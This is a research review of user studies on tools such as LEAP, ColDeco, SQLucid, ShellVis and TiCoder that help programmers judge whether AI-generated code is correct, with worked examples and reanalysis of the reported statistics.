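# User studies of tools that help programmers validate AI code suggestions

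## What validating a suggestion means and how studies score it

AI coding assistants use large language models to propose code to a programmer. Some, like the early versions of GitHub Copilot, complete the line or function that the programmer is typing. Newer ones work as agents and write whole features from a description in English. With either kind, the programmer has to decide whether a piece of proposed code (a *suggestion*) does what they wanted. This is often hard because a suggestion can run, read well and still be wrong in a case the programmer cares about. An *aid* is any tool feature that gives the programmer extra evidence or guidance for this decision, such as displays of the values a program computes, generated tests, highlights on doubtful passages, security warnings or comments from a second model. To test whether an aid works, researchers run controlled experiments that compare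 programmers who have it with programmers in a *control condition*, who do the same task without it.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines *validation* as deciding whether a suggestion matches the programmer's intent. This differs from writing code, and also from debugging, which looks for the cause of a known failure, and repairing, which removes that cause. A programmer who is validating does not yet know whether the code has an error. These activities overlap in a real session, so an experiment needs a rule for separating them. Ferdowsi and colleagues compared what each participant believed about the code with whether it was correct. A participant who spotted the error but ran out of time while fixing it counted as having validated successfully, but one who ran out of time while still checking did not.

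Without an aid, programmers mostly run the code and read it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, most of whom use AI assistants several times a day. To check code, 73.3% said they run it and look at the output, 66.4% trace the logic in their heads, 26.7% use unit tests and 20.7% ask a colleague to review it. A quarter read every line before running anything. Nearly all (99.1%) had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Careful readers reported fewer such episodes (a rank correlation of −.53), but both measures rely on the developers' own memories, and conscientious people may give more favorable answers to both questions.

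Running code usually shows only the final result. To see intermediate values, a programmer can add print statements, which write a variable's value to the screen, and run the program again. A debugger, which pauses the program at a chosen line, gives the same information without any edits, but programmers use it less. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, recorded 28 programmers working on Copilot's code and counted about 7.5 runs and 2.4 uses of the debugger per task.

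### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the possible outcomes for AI advice in general, and these outcomes apply directly to code.

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
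| **Programmer accepts it** | Correct acceptance decision | Over-reliance |
| **Programmer rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct acceptance decision |

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong suggestion without noticing the error. *Under-reliance* means not using a correct suggestion, either from distrust or for lack of time to check it. A programmer who notices an error, keeps most of the code and fixes the rest belongs in the bottom right cell, because they rejected the suggestion as written.

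Studies need a separate rate for each kind of mistake. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that they fail to use. Someone who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero but an under-reliance rate of 100%. A single overall score doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake, and it also depends on the error rate of the suggestions, which the experimenter chooses in a laboratory study. If 80% of the suggestions are right, a participant who accepts every one without looking makes 80% correct decisions.

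### What the other measures miss

Few experiments fill in the whole table. Many report something easier to collect.

Acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect, because the editor logs it, but it partly reflects habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in industrial data that developers and projects with a history of accepting suggestions accounted for a disproportionate share of acceptances. They used features like this history to build a model that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before it appears on screen.

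Decision time is an ambiguous measure of validation, because a programmer may decide quickly after seeing good evidence or without checking at all. It is also hard to tell when validation ends. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of Copilot users, reports that programmers took a mean of 6.11 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion after it appeared. But they kept checking suggestions after accepting them, and including that time raised the mean to 15.21 seconds. The median was 6.48 seconds, so a few long checks account for much of the total.

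Reviewers can also spend longer on code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four Python files to review. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. An eye tracker measured how long the reviewers' eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between rests; short jumps are associated with line-by-line reading. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds of looking, an increase of 60%, but the jumps stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

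Most studies measure effort with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. A low score is a good sign if the programmer's decisions are good, but blindly accepting suggestions is also about the least tiring strategy. Confidence ratings have a similar problem, because programmers who over-rely on suggestions by definition feel fine about the code.

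Some experiments instead count the tests the finished program passes after repair, or the vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) left in it. These outcomes matter, but they depend on too much besides validation. A participant can diagnose an error correctly but lack the skill to fix it, or can pass every test after discarding the suggestion and starting again, as some of Tang and colleagues' participants did. A program can also be free of vulnerabilities and still compute the wrong answer.

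### Designs and p-values

In a *within-subjects* design, every participant works in every condition. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in skill or reading speed largely cancel, and the study needs fewer participants. However, the order of conditions can affect the results, because people learn, tire, or carry habits from one condition into the next. Khojah and colleagues therefore rotated their files through eight orders, so that some reviewers saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. They also estimated order effects in their statistical model and found no credible sign of them.

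In a *between-subjects* design, each participant works in only one condition, so experience in one condition can't affect performance in another. However, chance differences between the groups affect the results more. With a dozen people in each group, two or three unusually strong programmers in the same group can look like the effect of an aid.

Studies usually guard against luck with the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed if the aid had no effect. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05. A small study can miss this threshold even when every failure is in one group. Suppose eight people have an aid and nine do not, and three people fail, all of them in the group without it. If the aid made no difference, the three failures could have fallen on any three of the 17 participants, which gives 680 equally likely combinations.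 In 84 of them, all three failures are in the group of nine. In another 56, which is a less likely outcome and so also counts, all three are in the group of eight. So p = (84 + 56)/680 = 0.206, the value Ferdowsi and colleagues report for each of two tasks in their live-values experiment. No arrangement of three failures among these 17 people could have reached 0.05. It would have taken five failures among the nine and none among the eight (p = 0.029).

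A high p-value in a study of this size therefore provides almost no information, and it does not prove that an aid is useless. A low p-value does not measure the size of the effect or the probability that the aid works. It is also weaker evidence when researchers test many things at once, because about one in 20 comparisons with no real effect will fall below 0.05 by chance.

### A warning about origin, and comments in the code

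Two experiments tested very simple interventions, and both show how the choice of task decides which cells of the table a study can fill.

Tang and colleagues studied how knowing that code came from a model affects programmers. They wrote prompts that led Copilot to produce faulty Java for three small projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. The 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the errors, and could use Copilot to help. Half of them were told at the start that Copilot had written the code, and 11 of the 14 who weren't told never guessed.

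The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.0417). With 12 bugs and 14 people in each group, that is about 97 repairs against 75. The informed group also reported more effort (6.39 against 5.60, p = 0.042) and spent less time on the instruction document. A single sentence about the code's origin therefore seems to have helped participants repair bugs, but the evidence for why it helped is weaker. Several of the behavioral differences, such as heavier use of Copilot and of code search, rest on a looser threshold of p < 0.10. Tang and colleagues also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared in the code as comments. However, the ratio they report, time on code divided by time on comments, was higher in the informed group, which suggests the opposite unless the ratio was inverted by mistake.

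The larger limitation is that every piece of code was faulty. Participants never had a correct suggestion to accept, so the experiment measured how well they repaired code, and being suspicious of all of it could only help. In a task that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, the same warning might lead people to reject correct ones (under-reliance).

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had the opposite problem. Their 173 programmers first tried to solve a JavaScript puzzle alone. They then received a solution from ChatGPT 4, with explanatory comments for only some participants, and could revise their own code. Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled the model's, ignoring comments. Participants who saw comments adopted more (a coefficient of 0.336, p = 0.027), and expertise did not detectably change this effect.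 The evidence is not strong. The paper prints p = 0.46 for the statistical model as a whole, which appears to be a typo for 0.046, based on the F statistic beside it.

All the solutions were correct, so more adoption meant more use of correct code. The study therefore can't show whether comments also make programmers more likely to adopt wrong code, which is what matters for validation. A response to Latif and colleagues' survey gives some reason to worry that they do. One developer described merging a change after only skimming it, because the model had supplied a confident explanation and a tidy summary of the edge cases the change supposedly handled.

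### Do people check more when checking is cheap?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, though not always consciously, whether to check AI advice by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. Most aids rest on this idea. When an explanation is as much work to check as the task is to do, many people go along with the AI. Earlier experiments had found that people accept wrong AI advice even when it comes with an explanation, and a common interpretation was that human judgment is biased towards doing so.

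Five studies with 731 participants tested this with mazes. A simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlight made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50 × 50 grid that is tedious to solve alone. When the path was instead given as a list of words ("left, up, right") that participants had to trace step by step, over-reliance was higher than with the highlight, and an exploratory analysis found no benefit over having no explanation. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze also led to less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent. In an exploratory condition with 15 people, a color change marked the point where the AI's path broke the rules, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

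A rough inequality captures the idea. A person checks when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong suggestion, and *c* the effort of checking. Aids mostly work on *c*.

The objection is that they may also lower *d*. They could not do so in the mazes, because the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so anyone who followed the line to its end was certain to find the error. Checks on code are seldom that complete. A run on one input shows only what happens on that input. The developers in Latif and colleagues' study described failures in code that had typically compiled and passed a quick demonstration, such as a server and a web page that no longer used the same data format, a fix that silently switched off input validation, and outdated packages. *How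 Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports conflicting findings about scientists and other people who program without being software engineers. Some studies found that looking over the resulting data by eye is a successful check, and others that it leads to overconfidence in wrong results.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer checks half of all suggestions with a method that catches 90% of errors, and so accepts 55% of the wrong ones. The programmer then switches to an effortless check that catches 40% of errors and uses it on every suggestion. They now accept 60% of the wrong ones, even though they check twice as often and probably feel more secure.

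## Seeing runtime values next to the code

A *runtime value* is the value that a variable holds at a given line while the program runs. Print statements and debuggers show these values only where the programmer asks for them, and the programmer has to ask again after every change. *Live programming* removes this work by having the editor run the program automatically whenever the code changes and display the values beside the lines that produced them. In *ShellVis*, Horowitz and Heer (2026) describe this as a four-step loop in which the programmer edits the code and the editor runs it, records what happens at each line and displays the record. Spreadsheets have always worked somewhat like this, since changing one cell updates every total that depends on it.

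Researchers had tested live programming on human-written code before they tried it on AI suggestions, and the results were mixed. *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* (Rein, Ramson and colleagues, 2024) reviews three controlled experiments. Among 57 beginners, automatic feedback made no measurable difference. Ten JavaScript programmers introduced as many defects with it as without it, but repaired them sooner with it. Among 29 students debugging spreadsheets, those with automatic feedback did better on one task and worse on another, and reported more confidence in their understanding.

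Rein and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 37 students who had used a live environment for at least nine months. The students fixed bugs faster with the live tools than without them (p = 0.04). But only 2 of their 148 patches were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tools improved correctness. The students were also used to the live tools, so losing them in the control condition may have slowed their work.

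Validating a suggestion is difficult in a way these experiments did not cover, because the programmer did not write the code and may have several candidates to compare.

### From prompt to values in LEAP

Ferdowsi and colleagues built LEAP (Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs), a Python editor, to test live programming in this setting. The programmer describes a function in a comment and presses Ctrl and Enter. Within seconds, a panel opens on the right with five suggestions from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. Each has a Preview button that inserts the code into the editor. Boxes beside the lines then show the values of the variables at each line and update with every edit. Previewing a different suggestion replaces both the code and the values, so the programmer can easily compare what the suggestions do as well as how they read.

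One task in the experiment, Bigram, was to write a function that finds the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string. If several pairs tie, the function should return the one that comes first alphabetically. One suggestion counted the pairs and then went through the counts looking for the largest. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
counts = {}
for i in range(len(s) - 1):
    pair = s[i:i+2]
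    counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
best, top = "", 0
for pair, n in counts.items():
    if n >= top:
        best, top = pair, n
return best
```

Suppose the string is *agtagt*. It contains *ag* twice, *gt* twice and *ta* once, so the right answer is *ag*. A live display would put these values beside the second loop:

| `pair` | `n` | `best` after this pass |
|---|---|---|
| ag | 2 | ag |
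| gt | 2 | gt |
| ta | 1 | gt |

The function returns *gt*. A programmer who only runs the code sees just that result, which looks right because *gt* is one of the most common pairs. The live display also shows the equal counts and the pass on which *gt* replaced *ag*.

Ferdowsi and colleagues illustrate the rest of the process with a fictional biologist, basing each of her steps on something they had seen a participant do. She notices the tie, previews another suggestion, sees immediately that it crashes, and goes back. She decides to collect the tied pairs in a list, sort it and return the first one, but she can't remember how to sort a list in Python. She types variants until the box beside the line shows a sorted list.

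### The experiment

Of the 17 participants, 15 were students and two were professional engineers. Eight had live values. The other nine used the same editor with a Run button and an output panel in place of the boxes, and could add print statements. Everyone chose from the same five suggestions for each task and had ten minutes. In Bigram, none of the five was correct. In the other task, Pandas (named after a Python library for working with tables), participants computed statistics from a table of dogs and filled any gaps with the average for the dog's size category. Two of the five Pandas suggestions were correct.

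Validation failed six times, always in the control group.

| | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram: over-reliance | 0 | 3 | 0.206 |
| Pandas: under-reliance | 0 | 3 | 0.206 |
| Bigram: median share of time in the suggestion panel | 24.7% | 36.6% | 0.14 |
| Pandas: median share of time in the suggestion panel | 14.1% | 30.5% | 0.02 |

Under-reliance here means running out of time while still checking. (Because of a numbering error, the paper applies the label to participants who ran out of time after correctly identifying the error, but its results use the definition given here.) The three cases of under-reliance in Pandas depend on the ten-minute limit, and some of these participants might have found a correct suggestion with more time. In Bigram, the three participants who over-relied submitted wrong code they were satisfied with, so those cases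 don't depend on the limit.

The recordings show fairly clearly what went wrong. In Bigram, one of the three never ran the code. The other two each ran only one suggestion and missed the tie. One of them also relied on the suggestion's incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In Pandas, one participant ran several suggestions without adding print statements, so only the one that already ended in a print statement produced visible output. Another added a print statement to each suggestion but lost track of which ones had looked right. The third printed pieces of several suggestions to combine them, but ran out of time.

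There is also some evidence that people succeeded because of the displayed values. Five of the eight participants with live values found the tie by looking at intermediate values, and the other three found it by reading the code or writing their own test cases. Of the nine people in the control group, five found the tie in a suggestion, only one of them through intermediate values. Another ignored the suggestions and wrote the function from scratch.

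Time in the suggestion panel is a rough measure of how long people read code before trying it. It was lower with live values in both tasks, but the difference was significant only in the Pandas task. Each participant also did one longer task in which they could prompt the model freely. In a string-rewriting task, the median share of time spent in the panel was 6.3% with live values and 15.5% without (p = 0.14), but in a task to draw a box plot the medians were almost equal, at 8.1% and 8.7%. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that people without live values could check the box plot code just as easily because the finished plot showed what each line had done. If so, live values are most useful when the final output doesn't show the steps that produced it.

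Live values did not make people significantly faster. With them, the median time was 35 seconds shorter in Pandas (p = 0.664) and 3 minutes 51 seconds longer in Bigram (p = 0.583). Accepting a wrong suggestion saves time, and when people who submitted wrong solutions are excluded, the Bigram median is 10 seconds shorter with live values. Confidence did not differ significantly either. In Bigram, the median participant without live values strongly agreed that their code was correct on the inputs they had seen, while the median participant with live values agreed (p = 0.097).

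The clearest difference was in perceived workload. On the NASA-TLX questions about the Pandas task, people with live values reported less mental demand (p = 0.039), effort (p = 0.015) and frustration (p = 0.0004), and thought they had performed better (p = 0.048). The test statistic for frustration was zero, so all eight people with live values reported less frustration than any of the nine without them. Because there were five questions on each of two tasks, the results close to 0.05 are weak evidence, but the difference in frustration is unlikely to be due to chance.

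On the Bigram task, responses did not differ significantly on any question, though participants with live values rated their own performance slightly worse. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to participants who found the error, ran out of time while fixing it, and knew that they had failed.

### How much six failures can show

With only three failures in each task, neither result could have reached significance, but a larger study could have settled the matter. The following estimates are not from the paper. If a third of the control group fails and nobody with live values does, 15 people per group would give five failures against none, and

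p = 2 × 3,003/142,506 = 0.042

Here 142,506 is the number of ways to choose five people out of 30, and 3,003 is the number of ways to choose all five from one group of 15. But a third is only an average, and five or more failures would occur in only about 60% of studies this size. A study would need about 19 people per group to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

The paper's data also support a stronger comparison than the one it reports. One control participant failed in both tasks, so five people account for the six failures. That means five of the nine people in the control group failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had live values (p = 0.029). This calculation isn't in the paper either, and it is somewhat suspect because it combines two kinds of mistake, and the idea of combining them came from looking at the results. The outcomes also depend on the researchers'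 judgments of what participants believed, which they made from recordings that showed who had live values.

Still, the failures all favor live values, and the recordings suggest a plausible reason. The experiment is decent evidence that live values helped people judge these two sets of suggestions, but very weak evidence of how large the benefit is. Later papers sometimes leave out this uncertainty. *ZORO* (2026), a paper on making coding tools follow a developer's rules, cites the experiment as showing that continuously displayed values reduce the problem of checking AI code, but omits that the difference in validation success was not statistically significant.

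### Inputs, code quality and repair

A value display shows only how the code behaves on the inputs someone supplies. In Bigram, the researchers supplied a string that contained a tie. With a string that had a single most common pair, every value on the screen would have been correct, and the faulty suggestion would have looked fine in either condition. The experiment therefore measured how well people noticed an error already on display, but not whether they would have thought of an input that exposes it.

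The *agtagt* example shows how this can mislead even a careful programmer. A natural repair is to change `>=` to `>`, so that a later pair no longer replaces an earlier one with the same count. The display then ends with *ag*, the right answer. But the repaired function returns whichever tied pair appears first in the string, which may not be the first alphabetically. For *gagag*, it returns *ga* instead of *ag*, while the original faulty version correctly returns *ag*. A programmer who checks only one of these strings will approve a wrong function because the live display shows the right answer for that string.

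How much runtime values help depends on what the code is for. Participants saw the Pandas task as a one-off job that only had to work on the given table, so correct values for that table were mostly enough to judge the code. They expected the Bigram function to work on any string. Across both groups, participants spent a larger share of their time in the suggestion panel in Bigram than in Pandas (medians of 31.7% and 17.0%, p = 0.04). Ten of the 17 mentioned short or readable code as a reason for choosing a suggestion. Runtime values don't help with that choice, since clumsy and clean code can produce the same values.

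The display also doesn't suggest how to fix the code. In the Bigram task, everyone with live values went on to debug the code, compared with two-thirds of the control group, but some of those with live values did not finish. Live values are useful to someone who already has a few possible fixes in mind and wants to see which one works, like the biologist with her sorting commands.

LEAP is also limited to complete programs that run, with inputs small enough for a person to follow. Ferdowsi and colleagues propose that AI could fill in missing values, generate test cases and predict which values are worth displaying. Someone would still have to decide whether the expected outputs in the generated test cases are right.

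### Helper columns and intermediate tables

Larger datasets make it harder to know where to look. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) tested one way to address this for spreadsheet users who never see the generated code. ColDeco is an Excel add-in that breaks a calculation into *helper columns*, each containing the result of one intermediate step.

In the ColDeco example, a column of initials is made from first, middle and last names, but it is blank for two of the 11 people. Clicking an Expand button adds columns for parts of the calculation, and a second click shows that the middle initial is marked EMPTY for anyone without a middle name. That error spreads to the final result. ColDeco also groups rows in which the code behaves alike and displays one *summary row* from each group, here one for the nine people whose initials are correct and one for the two whose initials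 are missing. With thousands of rows, this could bring a rare failure to the top of the screen, provided the data contains an example of it.

In the experiment, 24 spreadsheet users judged four generated columns, two of them correct and two with errors in a few rows. Each participant had helper columns for two of the four tasks. Every condition also included summary rows and English descriptions, so the experiment measured what helper columns add to those features.

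Nearly everyone recognized that the correct columns were correct. The faulty ones were harder to judge, and helper columns did not help. In a task about the popularity of TV shows, 2 of the 12 people with helper columns reached the right diagnosis, 6 reached a wrong one and 4 ran out of time. Of the 12 without helper columns, 7 were right, 3 were wrong and 2 ran out of time. The difference in wrong answers was not significant. For the difference in right answers, p = 0.09 (a calculation that is not in the paper). In the other faulty task, results were almost the same with and without helper columns.

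Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues think the TV task went badly because the code was a chain of conditions with the error in the last one. Participants had to click Expand four times to reach the values they needed, and each click added more columns. People with helper columns were also less confident in that task (p = 0.046), which suggests that the display overwhelmed them more than it misled them. Yet participants rated the usefulness of the values in helper columns 4.5 out of 5 on average, so opinions alone would have made the study look like a success.

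*SQLucid* (2024) describes a similar aid for database queries. The tool lists the steps of a generated query in plain English, such as "keep the records where month is January". Users can click a step to see the table at that point, or edit the step to correct the query. In a study with 30 participants, 85% of the queries that people completed with SQLucid were correct, compared with 56% and 67% for two earlier tools. How much the intermediate tables contributed is unclear, because SQLucid also differed from those tools in how it explained queries and how users corrected them.

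A smaller study with eight participants compared versions of the tool with different features. With the English explanation alone, people completed 4.9 of 8 tasks and got 81.6% of those right. When they could also see intermediate tables, they completed 5.9 tasks and got 83.5% right, so they produced about one more correct query in the same time and roughly the same number of wrong ones. Differences in confidence across the versions were highly significant, and one participant said that intermediate results made them confident in the final outcome. But accuracy rose by only about two percentage points among eight people, which isn't much reason for extra confidence.

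Together with LEAP, these experiments suggest that the important factor is how many steps a programmer must take to reach the telling value. In LEAP, the equal counts appeared beside the code as soon as someone previewed the suggestion. In ColDeco's TV task, the telling values took four clicks to reach, and people often failed to reach or recognize them. This comparison is loose, since the tasks and participants differed. There is also little direct evidence on how people use such displays. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026) notes that research on tools for data-heavy programs has mostly demonstrated the value of making intermediate data visible and has paid less attention to how practitioners use it to find discrepancies.

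### Running code before anyone has judged it

A live display has to run a suggestion before the programmer has decided whether to trust it, which can do damage if the suggestion is, for example, a script that deletes files. Horowitz and Heer's tool, ShellVis, addresses this problem for shell scripts, which are lists of commands to the operating system. It runs the script in a *sandbox*, a simulated copy of the file system, so the real files don't change. It then displays the output of each command and the files the command would add, change or remove.

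Seven programmers tried ShellVis on four tasks. In one, they started from a faulty script of the kind an AI assistant might write. The script was supposed to delete the directories named in a list, but the list contained a blank line. All seven gave the line-by-line display and the sandbox the highest possible rating for helpfulness. However, the study had no control condition, and participants were not allowed to use AI assistants, so it shows that they liked the tool but not whether it helps people judge AI suggestions better. Several participants pointed out that ShellVis displays only one pass through a loop at a time, with a slider to move between passes, so users can miss a strange result in a pass they don't view. The sandbox also covers only files, so a script could still send a harmful request over the network.

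Three participants said ShellVis would be a good way to check code from an AI assistant. Horowitz and Heer cite the LEAP experiment as encouraging but say the question needs further study.

Some newer tools for coding agents display the agent's steps instead of the program's values. An agent can run dozens of commands and edit many files before it returns a result. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which turns the record of an agent's run into a diagram. In an experiment with 20 people and ten recorded runs, participants answered questions about the runs more accurately and more quickly with the diagrams than with the plain log. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger for agents and tests whether people can explain an agent's behavior or find a bug in the agent's own program. These skills are useful for supervising an agent, but they differ from validating its code,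 because an agent can take sensible steps and still write a function that returns the wrong value, such as *gt* for *agtagt*.

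## Approving tests before choosing the code

A live display shows what a suggestion does on one input, but the programmer has to think of the input and know what the output should be. A *test* pairs an input with the output the code should give, so a computer can check whether the code passes. In the Bigram task, a test could pair the string *agtagt* with the output *ag*.

Among the scientists surveyed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 52.8% described checking AI code by running it to see whether it produced errors, but only 2.8% mentioned unit tests or a test suite. A model can write the tests, but then the expected outputs also come from a machine, and *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem. EvoSuite, an older test generator, takes its expected outputs from what the program currently does. TestPilot prompts a language model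 with the function's code, so its tests may repeat the code's errors. For the faulty Bigram suggestion, such a tool could produce a test with *gt* as the expected output for *agtagt*. The code would pass, and the test could reveal later changes in behavior, but passing would not be evidence that the code is correct.

The same test becomes useful if a tool shows it to the programmer and asks whether it is correct. Someone who wants ties broken alphabetically will answer no, which rules out every suggestion that returns *gt*. Even a wrong test can therefore help establish what the programmer wants. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists without saying whether the result may contain duplicates. By rejecting one generated test, the user establishes that it should not.

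### How TiCoder chooses its questions

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities, turns this idea into a procedure. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes an early version, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested a later one with programmers. It works as follows:

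1. The programmer describes a function in English and gives its name and parameters.
2. A language model generates a set of suggestions and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every suggestion and records which ones pass.
4. It shows the programmer the test that best divides the suggestions.
5. The programmer answers that correct code should pass the test, that it should fail, or that the function is undefined for that input, like the square root of a negative number.
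6. TiCoder discards the suggestions that contradict the answer and returns to step 4, until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.

The programmer ends up with a ranked list of the remaining suggestions and a set of approved tests, which can later show whether a change has broken the code. In one version of TiCoder, the programmer only judges a proposed output. In the other, the programmer supplies the right output, and TiCoder discards every suggestion that returns something else.

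To choose a test, TiCoder calculates

score = min(passes, fails) / max(passes, fails)

where *passes* and *fails* are the numbers of remaining suggestions that pass and fail it. The score is 1 when the suggestions split evenly and 0 when they all pass or all fail. An even split is useful because either answer removes half of the list.

Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should accept a string only if it is two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. Of the three suggestions, A wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, B wrongly allows more than two runs, and C is correct. The pass and fail results below are from the paper, but the inputs were chosen for this report to match them.

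| | Test 1: accept `Aa_bb` | Test 2: accept `aa_bb_cc` | Test 3: accept `aa_bb` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion A | pass | pass | pass |
| Suggestion B | fail | pass | pass |
| Suggestion C (correct) | fail | fail | pass |
| Score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose TiCoder shows test 1. The programmer says correct code should fail it, so TiCoder removes A. Of the two suggestions left, B passes test 2 and C fails it, so test 2 now has a score of 1. The programmer rejects that test too, and only C remains. If TiCoder had started with test 2, one answer would have been enough, because rejecting that test removes both A and B. The two tests have the same score at the start because the score doesn't depend on which answer is right.

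The example also shows why the programmer's answers matter. TiCoder ranks suggestions by how many generated tests they pass. Before the programmer answers any questions, A passes three tests, B two and C one. C is correct but ranks last because two of the three tests contain the same errors as the faulty code.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. In one benchmark problem, the top-scoring test gave an empty list to a function that counts zeros. Of 80 suggestions, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the calculation, so the score was 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which removes none of the suggestions.

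The score also gives low priority to errors that all the suggestions share. If every Bigram suggestion returned *gt* for *agtagt*, they would all fail the correct test, and that test would score 0. Yet it would be the most useful test to ask the user about, because the answer would show that every suggestion is wrong.

### Fifteen programmers and three tasks

Fakhoury and colleagues compared both versions of TiCoder with a control condition that showed a plain list of suggestions. Of the 15 participants, nine were PhD students and six worked in industry. Each did three tasks, one per condition, with up to 15 minutes per task. The tasks were the underscore function above, a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and one that finds the largest product of an increasing run of numbers.

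Every task had five suggestions, one of them correct. The four faulty ones came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and the correct one came from the benchmark that supplied the problems. Participants had to decide whether the list contained a correct suggestion and, if so, which one. They could copy the code into their own editor and run it, but they could not edit the suggestions or the prompt, so the experiment measured validation largely separately from repair.

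In the TiCoder conditions, participants first answered questions about two tests. One group judged a proposed output, while the other saw only the input and had to supply the output. If they answered correctly, three or four code suggestions remained. A response counted as correct only if the participant both answered the tests correctly and picked the right code, a stricter standard than in the control condition.

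| Reported mean | No tests | Judged a proposed output | Supplied the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0–1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time, including the tests (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

People who judged proposed outputs were right about twice as often as people without tests (p = 0.001). Those who supplied outputs were also right more often than people without tests, but the difference was not significant. Neither version of TiCoder had a significant effect on time. Both reduced the workload people reported on NASA-TLX questions (p = 0.007 for judging outputs and 0.012 for supplying them), with lower mental demand and effort in each case. Confidence did not differ significantly between conditions. People who supplied outputs were almost exactly as confident as those who judged them, even though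 they were right less often.

Although Fakhoury and colleagues state that participants used the three conditions equally often, the reported correctness scores do not seem to fit that design. If 15 people used each version once, every mean should be a multiple of 1/15, but 0.84 and 0.64 are not. Nearly all the averages in the paper's results fit 15 attempts without tests, 13 judging outputs and 17 supplying them, which would make the correctness scores 6 out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17. This reconstruction is not in the paper. If it is right, a simple comparison of 6 out of 15 with 11 out of 13 gives p = 0.024. That calculation ignores that the same people took part in both conditions, but it suggests that the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.001 implies.

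Most of the 15 participants in the TiCoder study were students. They evaluated code correctly about twice as often with the version of TiCoder that had them judge proposed outputs, but not with the other version. *Intent Formalization* later described the participants as professional developers and attributed the doubling to TiCoder in general.

### When the programmer gives a wrong answer

The missing-number task shows how the procedure can backfire. The function should find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. One test used the list [1, 2, 4, 6], for which the right output is 0. Everyone shown the proposed output 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3, the first gap inside the list.

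That answer makes TiCoder discard every suggestion that returns 0, including the correct one. Any remaining suggestions share the programmer's mistake, so they look right, and the programmer can succeed only by rejecting them all. With the plain list, the programmer would still have had the correct code to read and might have noticed why it returned 0. The guarantee in the 2022 description of TiCoder that it never discards a correct suggestion holds only if every answer is right.

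Wrong answers to the tests may explain most of the failures among people who supplied outputs. The reconstructed counts imply six failures, and the paper describes incidents that would account for all six. Three people would have given the wrong missing number, and one supplied a wrong output in the underscore task. The other two answered the tests correctly in the product task but chose the wrong code.

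The experiment may exaggerate this danger because the participants were interpreting another person's problem. In ordinary work, a programmer who wants the first gap inside the list would answer 3 and get the function they wanted. But even people who know what they want miscalculate or overlook edge cases, especially if the output is long.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, measured how accurately 18 computer science students answered questions about what a program should do. Their tool, Socrates, uses multiple-choice questions. One might be whether a table with several rows for the same user should become one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. The students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they used other tools that required them to supply the output for a specific input. They took about as long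 to answer in either format.

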